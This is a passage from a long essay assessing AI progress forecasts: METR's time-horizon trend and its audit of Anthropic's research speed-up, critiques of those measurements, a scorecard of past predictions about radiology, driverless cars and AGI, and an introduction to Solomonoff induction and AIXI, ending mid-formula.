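In autumn 2026 METR reported evidence that the trend might be getting steeper. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 people there. METR's main conclusion, as reported by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, was that as of October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

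The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic calculates from many test scores. From October 2025, it rose 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that most of the speed-up by October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. METR's best guess for that share was about 80%, according to Rodriguez's *AI is now building AI twice as fast*.

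If time horizons keep their past relation to such indexes, doubling the pace would halve the doubling time, and the wait for a time horizon of one working month would fall from 16 months to eight. If the pace rose by a factor of 1.3 to 3, which is METR's range, the wait would be between five and 12 months.

Readers can check only part of the case. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the material was commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the removal made METR's work harder to check. METR could say only what kind of access it had, that Anthropic had removed material, and that some conclusions depended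 on the removed material.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to the public part. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs tend to produce a single jump in ability. Ord thought that, allowing for this, the index had risen only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the index wasn't METR's main reason, only the part that Anthropic had left in. That may well be true, but readers then have to accept the conclusion on evidence they can't see. The conclusion is a little more credible because METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it wasn't confirming its own forecast.

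Other companies' data suggest a smaller change. Between August 2025 and the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's models gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for the whole field since late 2024. These figures come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. They imply a speed-up of only 17%, although OpenAI also uses AI heavily in its research. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on METR's result using public data but, according to Rodriguez, ended up convinced by it.

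Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model gave a far larger estimate, saying that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR found such answers hard to interpret. If the answers were right, most of the extra work had not turned into faster progress.

### Unrealistic tasks and few human baselines

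All of these results concern tasks that a computer or another model can grade. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace skilled workers. None of the tasks involves working with other people or competing against them, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. METR had rated its tasks for "messiness", and no model at the time succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, a result Witkin thinks should have been the headline.

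Witkin worries even more about the human completion times. For the 97 tasks in the largest set, METR had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task, mostly by people its employees knew. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, so they made more by working slowly, although METR also offered bonuses for speed. He also found that 11 of the 35 groups of tasks he could check had public solutions, which a model might have memorised.

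How much this harms a forecast depends on the kind of error. If people took twice as long as they needed on every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would be the same. Correcting the error would make a forecast date later by one doubling, or four to seven months. An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious, because it changes the slope. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, so the part of the chart that matters most for forecasts has the weakest data. Better data would be expensive. Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

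METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that agents do worse when people judge the whole result. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the length of task AI can complete differs greatly between them. Its November tasks addressed some of Witkin's complaints, and the results confirmed part of his suspicion. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results come from a single point in time, so they can't show how fast models are improving at such work.

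Costa's August 2026 audit raises a different worry, that many forecasts that look independent may share the same errors. Of the 71 quantitative results on AI progress that Costa collected, 52 came from METR's time-horizon project. Only seven of the 62 AI systems in the audit had both a time horizon and a public estimate of training compute, so outsiders can't properly test whether compute explains the trend. Costa concludes that a forecast date depends on which version of which test is used, but not that forecasting is impossible.

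### Success half the time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that METR's headline figure requires an AI to succeed only half the time, while the main problem with these systems has been reliability. He expected the chart to have plenty of room left if the AI had to succeed 80% of the time, and more at 95%, although people had said that Mythos "broke" the chart because it had nearly exhausted the tasks.

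A commenter on his essay added that how useful a 50% success rate is depends on who checks the work. A researcher can run an agent and keep only the good results, but a company that sends the output straight to customers has no chance to discard the bad ones.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. The fitted curve for GPT-5 does give a rough idea of its size:

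| Success rate | GPT-5's time horizon | Doublings below the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 0 |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 2.5 |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 5.2 |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 8.1 |

If the curve kept this shape while the horizon doubled every 4.3 months, AI would reach 99% reliability on a given task 35 months after reaching 50%. For month-long tasks, it would reach 50% in June 2027 and 99% in about May 2030. At the slower rate, it wouldn't reach 99% until the start of 2033. So Marcus is right that the headline makes AI look better than it is, but on these assumptions his objection only pushes the forecast back by a few years.

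The evidence mostly supports the assumption that the 50% and 80% horizons follow parallel trends. METR finds that they have grown at similar rates, and Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% and exactly on it at 80%. By early 2026 the best 80% horizon was about four hours.

### Real work inside AI companies

Data from the companies themselves are less encouraging. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* used figures released by OpenAI and Google on how their researchers' AI agents performed at everyday work. In November 2026, he estimated that the agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the METR trend were 33 to 41 times longer. Some of this gap was expected, since an expert who knows a project may finish up to ten times faster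 than the people METR timed. But Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicted.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some of the underlying numbers:

| Human time the task would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Applying METR's logistic curve to these figures gives rough time horizons, if 2.8 and 5.7 hours represent the two ranges. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, a pace at which it would take about a year and a half to double. The 80% estimate is uncertain because it requires extrapolating the curve far below two hours, though it matches Naam's estimate for October.

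If this is right, the agents improved at real work about as fast as METR's trend at 50% success, and Naam's slowdown is in reliability. The gap between the two thresholds would then be widening, which would support Marcus's objection more strongly than METR's own data do. But OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed the tasks they gave the agents as the agents got better, and harder tasks would hide some of the improvement.

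Two other tests show agents well short of the people they might replace. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a comparison of agents with human contributors to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The people spent the equivalent of about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. The two best agents, with budgets of up to $10,000, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and at budgets above $3,300 no agent was better value than a person. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, did Epoch AI's own work to the standard it expects of an employee.

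### Which abilities lie higher up the line

A forecaster could accept every measurement and still not know what an AI with a month-long horizon would be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point about another chart, OpenAI's plot of how well its models predict text, when he said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which height. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on that chart, although they came out almost three years apart and the later model could do far more.

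Hours of human work are easier to understand than a score for predicting text, and METR's chart gives definite information about software but much less about other work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained in 2025 that people were treating the original study as a forecast of AGI within five years, when it had predicted only that AI would do month-long programming tasks. Nobody has shown that an AI that can do such tasks could also choose a worthwhile research question or run a company. The useless test designs in METR's November results are a reason not to assume it could.

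The mismatch can also make a forecast too cautious. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that AI's scores on mathematics tests had not started rising much faster, even as AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A chart of those scores would have given little warning of these solutions.

Even people who know the chart well can misjudge the next point on it. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Biological Anchors report and now works at METR, made forecasts for the year. The following month, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative.

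### Extending a trend without knowing its cause

The other argument of principle is that a rising line on a chart gives no reason to expect the rise to continue unless someone can explain what causes it. Marcus calls this mistake the "trillion pound baby fallacy", after a baby that doubles its weight in its first few months but doesn't keep doubling it until college. We know a baby's growth will slow because we have seen other children grow up. We have no such earlier cases for AI, so a forecaster needs a cause for the trend, and people have proposed several.

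In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. According to Newsroom America, this has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Marcus thinks that much of the recent advance came from adding tools such as code interpreters rather than scaling up the models. Ge and colleagues' model of two technologies implies that growth will stop unless researchers find a third. Todd reports the opposite view, that an AI which has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should need little more to manage several months. Each doubling of task length would then come sooner than the last, as it also would if AI keeps speeding up AI research.

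These explanations fit the same history but lead to very different futures. The table starts from 12 hours and lets the first doubling take 4.3 months:

| Each later doubling takes | Time to reach one working month | Time to reach six working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 14 months | 28 months |
| The same time | 16 months | 43 months |
| 10% more time than the one before | 19 months | 69 months |

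The cause hardly matters when predicting when AI will complete tasks that take a working month. A forecaster who knows nothing about reinforcement learning will be off by only a few months, less than the error from not knowing Opus 4.6's true horizon. But for tasks that take six working years, the cause matters more than any other factor. The first row even implies an infinite horizon after 43 months, so the simple formula must fail at some point. Ho and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own three-year forecast, which ignored whatever drives the trend and might miss a slowdown.

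Schubert puts the burden of proof on sceptics, while Bouchard puts it on anyone who extends a chart without naming a cause. Alexander makes Schubert's demand more specific by asking people who say that AI will never reach some worrying level to either present a model, with figures for data centres and algorithmic progress, or fall back on Lindy's law.

Schubert's argument is stronger for the next doubling or two. The trend has survived several changes of method since 2019, so anyone who expects it to stop next year is making a surprising claim and should give a reason. Bouchard's argument is stronger for human-level AI, because anyone who uses the chart to predict when it will arrive needs to identify a cause that will last that long and argue that the chart measures the right abilities.

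Alexander's demand is also hard to meet because AI companies hold much of the evidence a good model would need. Costa's audit found no public estimate of training compute for any of the closed models it covered from 2026. METR looked for bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic over the next 12 months and saw no significant ones. But its view changed several times as it received more data, and Anthropic removed the analysis from the public report.

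## Announcements of imminent breakthroughs since 2016

Much of what the public hears about AI comes from researchers and executives who predict what is about to happen. Enough of their deadlines have now passed to compare the predictions with the results. The same comparison works for equally confident claims that a method had reached its limits or that a product was far away.

### Radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. He reasoned that a network could learn from far more scans than any doctor ever sees, but he had no trial comparing networks with radiologists.

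The ten years ended in November 2026, and hospitals still employ radiologists. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. That year Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

His claim about images has some support. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading work by 44%. But radiologists still read the scans in the AI group, so the trial didn't test whether hospitals could do without them.

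"Do better than radiologists" can mean reading a scan more accurately or doing the whole job, which includes advising other doctors and carrying out procedures. Hinton's evidence was about reading scans, but his advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if AI could do the whole job. An American radiologist trains for about five years after medical school, so closing programmes in 2017 would have caused harm from around 2022, when there would have been almost no newly trained radiologists.

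### Driverless cars

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, gave a series of dates that the roboticist Rodney Brooks collected in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019):

| Year of claim | What Musk said would happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Teslas would have "complete autonomy" | 2017 |
| 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 |
| 2017 | People could safely sleep in their Teslas | About 2019 |
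| 2019 | A million cars would drive so reliably that "no one needs to pay attention" | 2020 |

Tesla missed all four deadlines. In response to the last claim, Brooks correctly predicted that on 31 December 2020 no Tesla taxis would be carrying the public on ordinary streets without a safety driver.

Musk was not unusual. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, revisits a 2017 chart of 20 predictions about driverless cars by major executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late. He doesn't count a car as driverless if it can call a remote human for help, so a more lenient judge might mark some of the 18 as late instead of failed.

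The executives had working prototypes, but so had researchers thirty years earlier. Brooks (2017) describes a van that drove itself for 20 kilometres on a German motorway in 1987, at 90 kilometres an hour, and a minivan that crossed the United States in 1995 with nobody touching the wheel or pedals. Treating such drives as proof that the product was close was an example of the first-step fallacy. Most driving is routine, and the rare situations delayed the product. In 2019 Uber wanted its safety drivers to intervene only once every 13 miles, and was well short of that target.

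Robotaxis have since become a real service. Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project, was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. That month it gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California, or about 51,000 a day. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, adds that its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

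Self-driving cars still depend on people. During a power failure across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, and some stopped to request confirmation from remote staff. The requests piled up, and the waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for jobs like shutting a door that a passenger left open. Tesla is further behind. It promised 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of 2025, then reduced the number to about 60, with an employee in the front seat of each.

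The executives were years too early, but anyone who concluded from their failures that driverless taxis would never work was also wrong.

### "90% of the code"

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve months. He based this on what his company was seeing and gave no figures that an outsider could check.

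He also didn't say whose code he meant. His prediction was wrong for the whole industry but roughly right for Anthropic. In October 2025, a month after the longer deadline, Google's parent company, one of the most eager adopters of AI, told investors that AI was generating nearly half of its code. He said that autumn that the 90% figure already held at Anthropic, and in January 2026 Anthropic gave a range of 70% to 90%.

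Even a verified 90% would be hard to interpret. The figure might count every line an AI produces or only the lines that end up in a product, and temporary scripts that nobody keeps could greatly inflate the first count. The figure also makes the change sound bigger than it is. Suppose a programmer spends 30% of the day typing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI takes over 90% of the typing and nothing else, it saves 27% of the day and makes the programmer only about 1.4 times as productive.

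### AI 2027

A few weeks later, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made a much more detailed claim in *AI 2027*, a story of the next few years in which AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They expected the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade to be "enormous, exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution". Their evidence included trend extrapolations, war games, expert feedback and Daniel Kokotajlo's experience as an OpenAI employee.

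In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note that 2027 had been its most likely year for AGI and that its median forecasts were somewhat later. The most likely year can easily differ from the median. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, even if the chance of AGI by the end of it is only 25%. But the title had made 2027 memorable, and many readers had taken that year as the forecast.

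The scenario's great merit is that it contained many numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked them in February 2026. Some of the results:

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | June | October |

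In February, they estimated that overall measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, with more data, they had raised this to about 75%. They graded themselves, which is a reason for some caution, though they averaged the results by category, the less flattering of two methods. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% in February.

The forecast put full coding automation at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At 65% of the forecast pace, these intervals become 32 and 51 months, so full coding automation would come around the end of 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. At 75%, the dates are August 2027 and December 2028.

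The group's forecasts have moved more than this. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they had expected, and Kokotajlo moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also admitted that nobody knew what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough.

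METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if METR was right, AI was speeding up AI research five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, though Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had used a model that gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026.

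The figures of 75% of the pace and five months ahead are compatible because they measure different things. The first averages many indicators up to July, while the second covers only AI's contribution to research, and much of the evidence for it is secret. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who had expected fast progress all along, still put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. The scenario's main claim remains open until the end of 2027. The group behind it moved its forecast later and then earlier within a year, so it probably can't date the event to within a year or two.

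### The confident dismissals

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. It began with Hinton's prediction about radiologists, which had not come true. Marcus argued that large language models were unreliable, and that the measures that improved as the models grew did not capture real comprehension. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with older methods that manipulate symbols.

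In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (March 2022), Gary Marcus gave no date and named no result that would prove him wrong. ChatGPT came out eight months later, and GPT-4 four months after that. Marcus can fairly point out that models still make things up, and that the best systems now use tools such as code interpreters, which he regards as a step toward the approach he favors. But his title implied that large neural networks would improve little, and they improved enormously.

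Marcus was as definite about the AI 2027 scenario. In November 2025, he wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that "AGI ain't actually coming in 2027." One of his reasons was that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. A year later, Kokotajlo no longer agreed. Marcus may still turn out to be right about 2027, but he stated the outcome as fact two years before it could be known.

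Brooks, one of the sceptics, published dated predictions about driverless cars, robotics and space travel on 1 January 2018, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He has worked in AI since 1976, and his companies have put robots into millions of homes. In his eighth scorecard, he concludes that his predictions held up pretty well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. For example, he had hoped that by now somebody would have demonstrated a robot that carries a parcel from a van to inside a front door, but nobody has.

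He also said that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and would come from ideas already in print. Language models fit this prediction well, although he says he had no idea it would be them.

Most of his predictions give the earliest year in which something will happen, so they fail only if it happens sooner. This makes them easier to get right than they look. For example, he said electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so the prediction counts as correct even though he now calls it probably wildly optimistic.

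One of the events Brooks predicted came early. He said no driverless taxi would take people between arbitrary points in a major American city before 2032, but by the start of 2025 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, in his words, "looks and feels like this". He doesn't count it as a miss, because remote humans help the cars and everyone in 2018 was promising cars that needed no such help. That is a fair reading of what he meant, but his date would have badly misled anyone who used it to plan a taxi business.

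He was also too cautious about how fast Waymo would spread. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he ruled out driverless taxis in 50 big American cities before 2028, this time allowing for remote help. He expected Waymo to be in ten cities at the end of 2026 and to need five times as many a year later. It was in 14 by September, so it would need about three and a half times as many, but his prediction will probably still hold.

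Brooks's longest forecast is his weakest. In 2019 he argued that an AGI must at least be able to drive, so it can't arrive before driverless cars do. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's driverless car project, had said that such cars would join the roads over 30 to 50 years, and Brooks concluded that AGI was further off still. He had given 2200 as the date for AGI in a survey and by then preferred 2300. A commenter pointed out that in the same interviews Urmson expected small deployments within five years. The 30 to 50 years was mainly the time needed to spread the technology, and a machine can have an ability long before millions of copies are on the road.

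Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's self-driving software, changed his mind much faster. In October 2025 he described the output of AI agents as slop and thought AGI was about a decade away. He had just written a small language-model project mostly by hand because the coding agents he tried weren't helpful enough. In December, as Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C.*, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He later said that in a few weeks he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself to having agents write about 80%.

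The difference was mostly a new generation of models, and Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours gives most of the credit to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November. Karpathy's October judgement was probably accurate about the tools he had tried, but it was out of date within two months. His reversal was only about coding agents, however, and does not show that his estimate of a decade to AGI was wrong.

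### How promising work comes to look finished

Demonstrations can mislead because people choose which ones to show. In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving itself, with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. The company's director of Autopilot software later testified that the team had mapped the route in advance, that drivers had taken over during test runs, and that a car had hit a fence while trying to park itself. He said the video was meant to show what Tesla might build rather than what customers could buy.

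Brooks has similar complaints about humanoid robots. Companies publish videos of robots handling objects on their own, but by his account a person controls the robot remotely whenever there is a live audience. The dances and somersaults are routines the robots have practised for the exact floor they perform on.

A video of a robot succeeding can be almost worthless as evidence if its makers chose it from many attempts. If a robot succeeds at a task one time in ten and its makers film 20 attempts, they have an 88% chance of getting at least one success to publish. A viewer who sees only that clip can hardly tell the robot from one that nearly always succeeds, but would learn a lot from the number of attempts.

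Companies also have a financial reason to announce imminent breakthroughs. Tesla's customers paid in advance for self-driving software, and Brooks thinks many did so because they expected their cars to earn money as taxis. Marcus says that even frightening scenarios like AI 2027 are "practically marketing materials" for AI companies, since investors will pay more for a company that might soon build AGI. Executives would probably make such claims whether or not they were true, so the claims are weak evidence that a breakthrough is near.

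In December 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that leaders of humanoid-robot companies were saying their own industry was overhyped. Their commercial interest in saying the opposite makes them more believable. Sceptics have interests too. Brooks's current company sells warehouse robots that work without remote operators, and he contrasts them with Waymo's cars.

People can keep defending a failed claim if its wording is vague. "Self-driving" used to mean a car that needed no human help, and now usually means a taxi with no driver on board. Brooks borrows Marvin Minsky's term "suitcase words" for words like "learn", "understand" and "play", each of which covers many different abilities. Headlines apply these words to programs that have only one of those abilities. Brooks's own predictions can also be vague. He predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will "remain pathetic" beyond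 2036, and it is hard to imagine a robot hand that would clearly prove him wrong.

He explains the problem best by distinguishing performance from competence. If a person says a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can safely assume they also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone could eat one. People acquire these abilities together, so doing one task well is good evidence of a person's wider competence. In 2017 an image-labelling program could produce the same caption but contained none of the other information, so people who judged it as they would judge a person greatly overestimated it.

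That example is out of date, since today's models can answer all of his questions about Frisbees. The general point still applies, because a machine can have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people. A person who could do the mathematics that AI now does could surely also design a useful test of AI, but when models designed such tests, METR's staff found none of them useful.

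The same habit misleads sceptics. A person who makes absurd mistakes on simple problems is unlikely to be brilliant at hard ones, but a language model may do both. Brooks's argument from cars to AGI has this weakness, because he assumed that a machine would master driving, which is easy for people, long before it matched human intelligence. That would be true of a machine that can do everything, but AI was winning olympiad medals in mathematics while self-driving cars still needed help with a broken traffic light.

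### What insiders can see

The best reason to listen to people with a financial interest in AI is that they have seen things others haven't. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, sometimes for months, so when an employee says something is imminent, it may already exist. Anthropic's staff were presumably using Opus 4.5 while Karpathy was still judging its predecessors.

The clearest case is the speed of research at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi reports that about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic stated in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 that AI was speeding up its progress at least 1.5-fold. Many outsiders discounted this. Ryan Greenblatt, a respected AI safety researcher, had expected a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for the year. METR's report then supported Anthropic's claim. Zvi argues that the people with secret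 information had been "shouting from the rooftops" and that others should have believed them without METR's report.

He has a point, although METR relied on the company's own data, so its estimate isn't a fully independent check. Public models alone could also have misled an honest observer, because they showed one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no clear change of pace. The acceleration became visible only when Anthropic added its unreleased models to the chart.

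But the car executives had better data on their vehicles than anyone, and their forecasts were still wrong. They could see how well the cars drove, but they had to guess how long the remaining problems would take to solve. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, also has a mixed record as a forecaster. In mid-2026, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marked him wrong for expecting secret algorithms to give American companies a lasting lead, since Chinese models were only three to six months behind. It left his 2027 date for AGI open.

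Kokotajlo made his most impressive forecast in 2021, before ChatGPT and before he joined OpenAI, when he had no unreleased results to work from. It was a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026. Four years later, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described it as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history. Inside access seems to help most with predicting what insiders can already observe, such as how much of their own code AI writes, and much less with predicting what will happen in hospitals or on the roads.

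### Which claims held up

The accuracy of these claims depended most clearly on whether they concerned what a machine can do or how widely people use it. Sceptics were most accurate about adoption and about anything involving robots, while optimists were most accurate about software, where their predictions were often premature by months rather than decades. Both were partly right about Waymo's taxis and AI-supported breast screening. Neither expertise nor confidence separated the good claims from the bad ones, and Hinton, Karpathy and the car executives all knew their subjects as well as anyone.

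The more accurate optimistic claims extended something that already worked and that somebody was measuring, such as OpenAI's revenue or the share of code that AI wrote at one company. The worst claims, both optimistic and pessimistic, depended on an assumption about an unsolved problem. The car executives assumed that their cars would soon handle rare situations, and Marcus assumed that making networks larger would not overcome their weaknesses.

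These patterns come from only eight people or groups, counting the car executives as one group. Most of their claims are famous, often because they failed conspicuously, and it is easy to find a rule that fits eight cases once the outcomes are known. The largest graded collection for comparison is the State of AI Report's own record of 69 forecasts, made between 2018 and 2025. Its staff, who also chose the questions, graded 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a success rate of 48%.

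## Whether a theory of intelligence exists, and whether AI needs one

The worst forecasts since 2016, hopeful and sceptical alike, relied on a guess about a problem nobody had solved. A theory of intelligence could replace some of that guesswork if it defined intelligence precisely enough to settle disagreements about whether a machine has it, specified what resources, such as compute and data, are enough to produce it, and predicted a system's abilities before anyone builds it. Structural engineers can do all of this for a bridge. They agree on what it means to bear a load, can calculate how much steel is enough, and know before construction which lorries will be able to cross.

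### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The most complete definition came out of work on prediction. Ray Solomonoff, who attended the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, went on to ask how an ideal reasoner would predict the next item in a sequence without knowing anything about its origin. His method, Solomonoff induction, has four steps:

1. List every computer program that would have printed the sequence so far.
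2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−*l*), where *l* is its length in bits. This is the chance of writing that exact program by flipping a coin for each bit.
3. For each possible next item, add up the weights of the programs that print it, and turn the totals into probabilities.
4. When the next item arrives, discard the programs that got it wrong and repeat.

If a 20-bit program and a 30-bit program both fit the data, the shorter one gets 1,024 times as much weight. This is a numerical version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. If a program of *K* bits can describe the process that produces an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, the squared errors in the method's predicted probabilities are guaranteed to add up, on average, to no more than about 0.35 × *K* over the whole sequence. For a 1,000-bit process, the predictions should be wrong by one half or more at most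 about 1,400 times.

Around 2000 Marcus Hutter extended this from predicting to acting. His ideal agent, AIXI, considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, weights them as Solomonoff did, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the idea into a measure, starting from the admission that nobody really knows what intelligence is. They wanted one scale for people, dogs, flies and chatbots. IQ would not do, because it ranks people against a group, and the population of machines keeps changing. After surveying about 70 informal definitions, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

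Υ(π) = sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Simple environments dominate the sum. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 5 and 10 bits. An agent that earned 0.9 in the simple one and 0.1 in the complex one would score 0.028. An agent that earned 0.8 in the simple one and 1.0 in the complex one would score 0.026, because the simple environment has a weight of 1/32 and the complex one has a weight of 1/1024. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

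Nobody can calculate these scores, because they depend on K, which can't be calculated. Suppose a program could find K, the complexity of any string. A programmer could use it in a second program, perhaps 10,000 bits long including the first, that goes through every string in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But a 10,000-bit program printed that string, so its complexity is at most 10,000 bits. This contradiction means that no program can find K for every string.

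K also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, but a change of 100 bits alters an environment's weight by a factor of about 10^30. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of language "highly nontrivial", citing work by Jan Leike and Hutter. They showed that a perverse choice can make even AIXI follow one routine forever, because it assigns a very high probability to disaster if it does anything else.

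The definition is precise once someone has fixed the language, but it can't show where people fall on the scale, because nobody can compute a person's score either. The 2011 paper made it more practical by testing agents on a random sample of short programs. The theory is much less useful for estimating the resources a machine would need. AIXI needs infinite compute, and Hutter's limited version, which considers all programs up to *l* bits long for up to *t* steps each, needs roughly *t* × 2^*l* steps for every decision. If *l* is 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, that is more than 10^301 steps. By comparison, the largest anchor in Cotra's report, the whole of evolution, was 10^41 FLOP. The theory also doesn't predict which abilities a machine of realistic size will have. Legg co-founded DeepMind three years after the 2007 paper, and the company had its successes with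 neural networks instead.

### What learning theory guarantees

Statistical learning theory deals with a narrower problem, which is when a rule that works on past examples will also work on new ones. If a learner chooses among *H* possible rules after seeing *n* random examples, then with probability 1 − δ the gap between its error rate on those examples and its error rate on new ones is at most

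√[(ln *H* + ln(2/δ)) / 2*n*]

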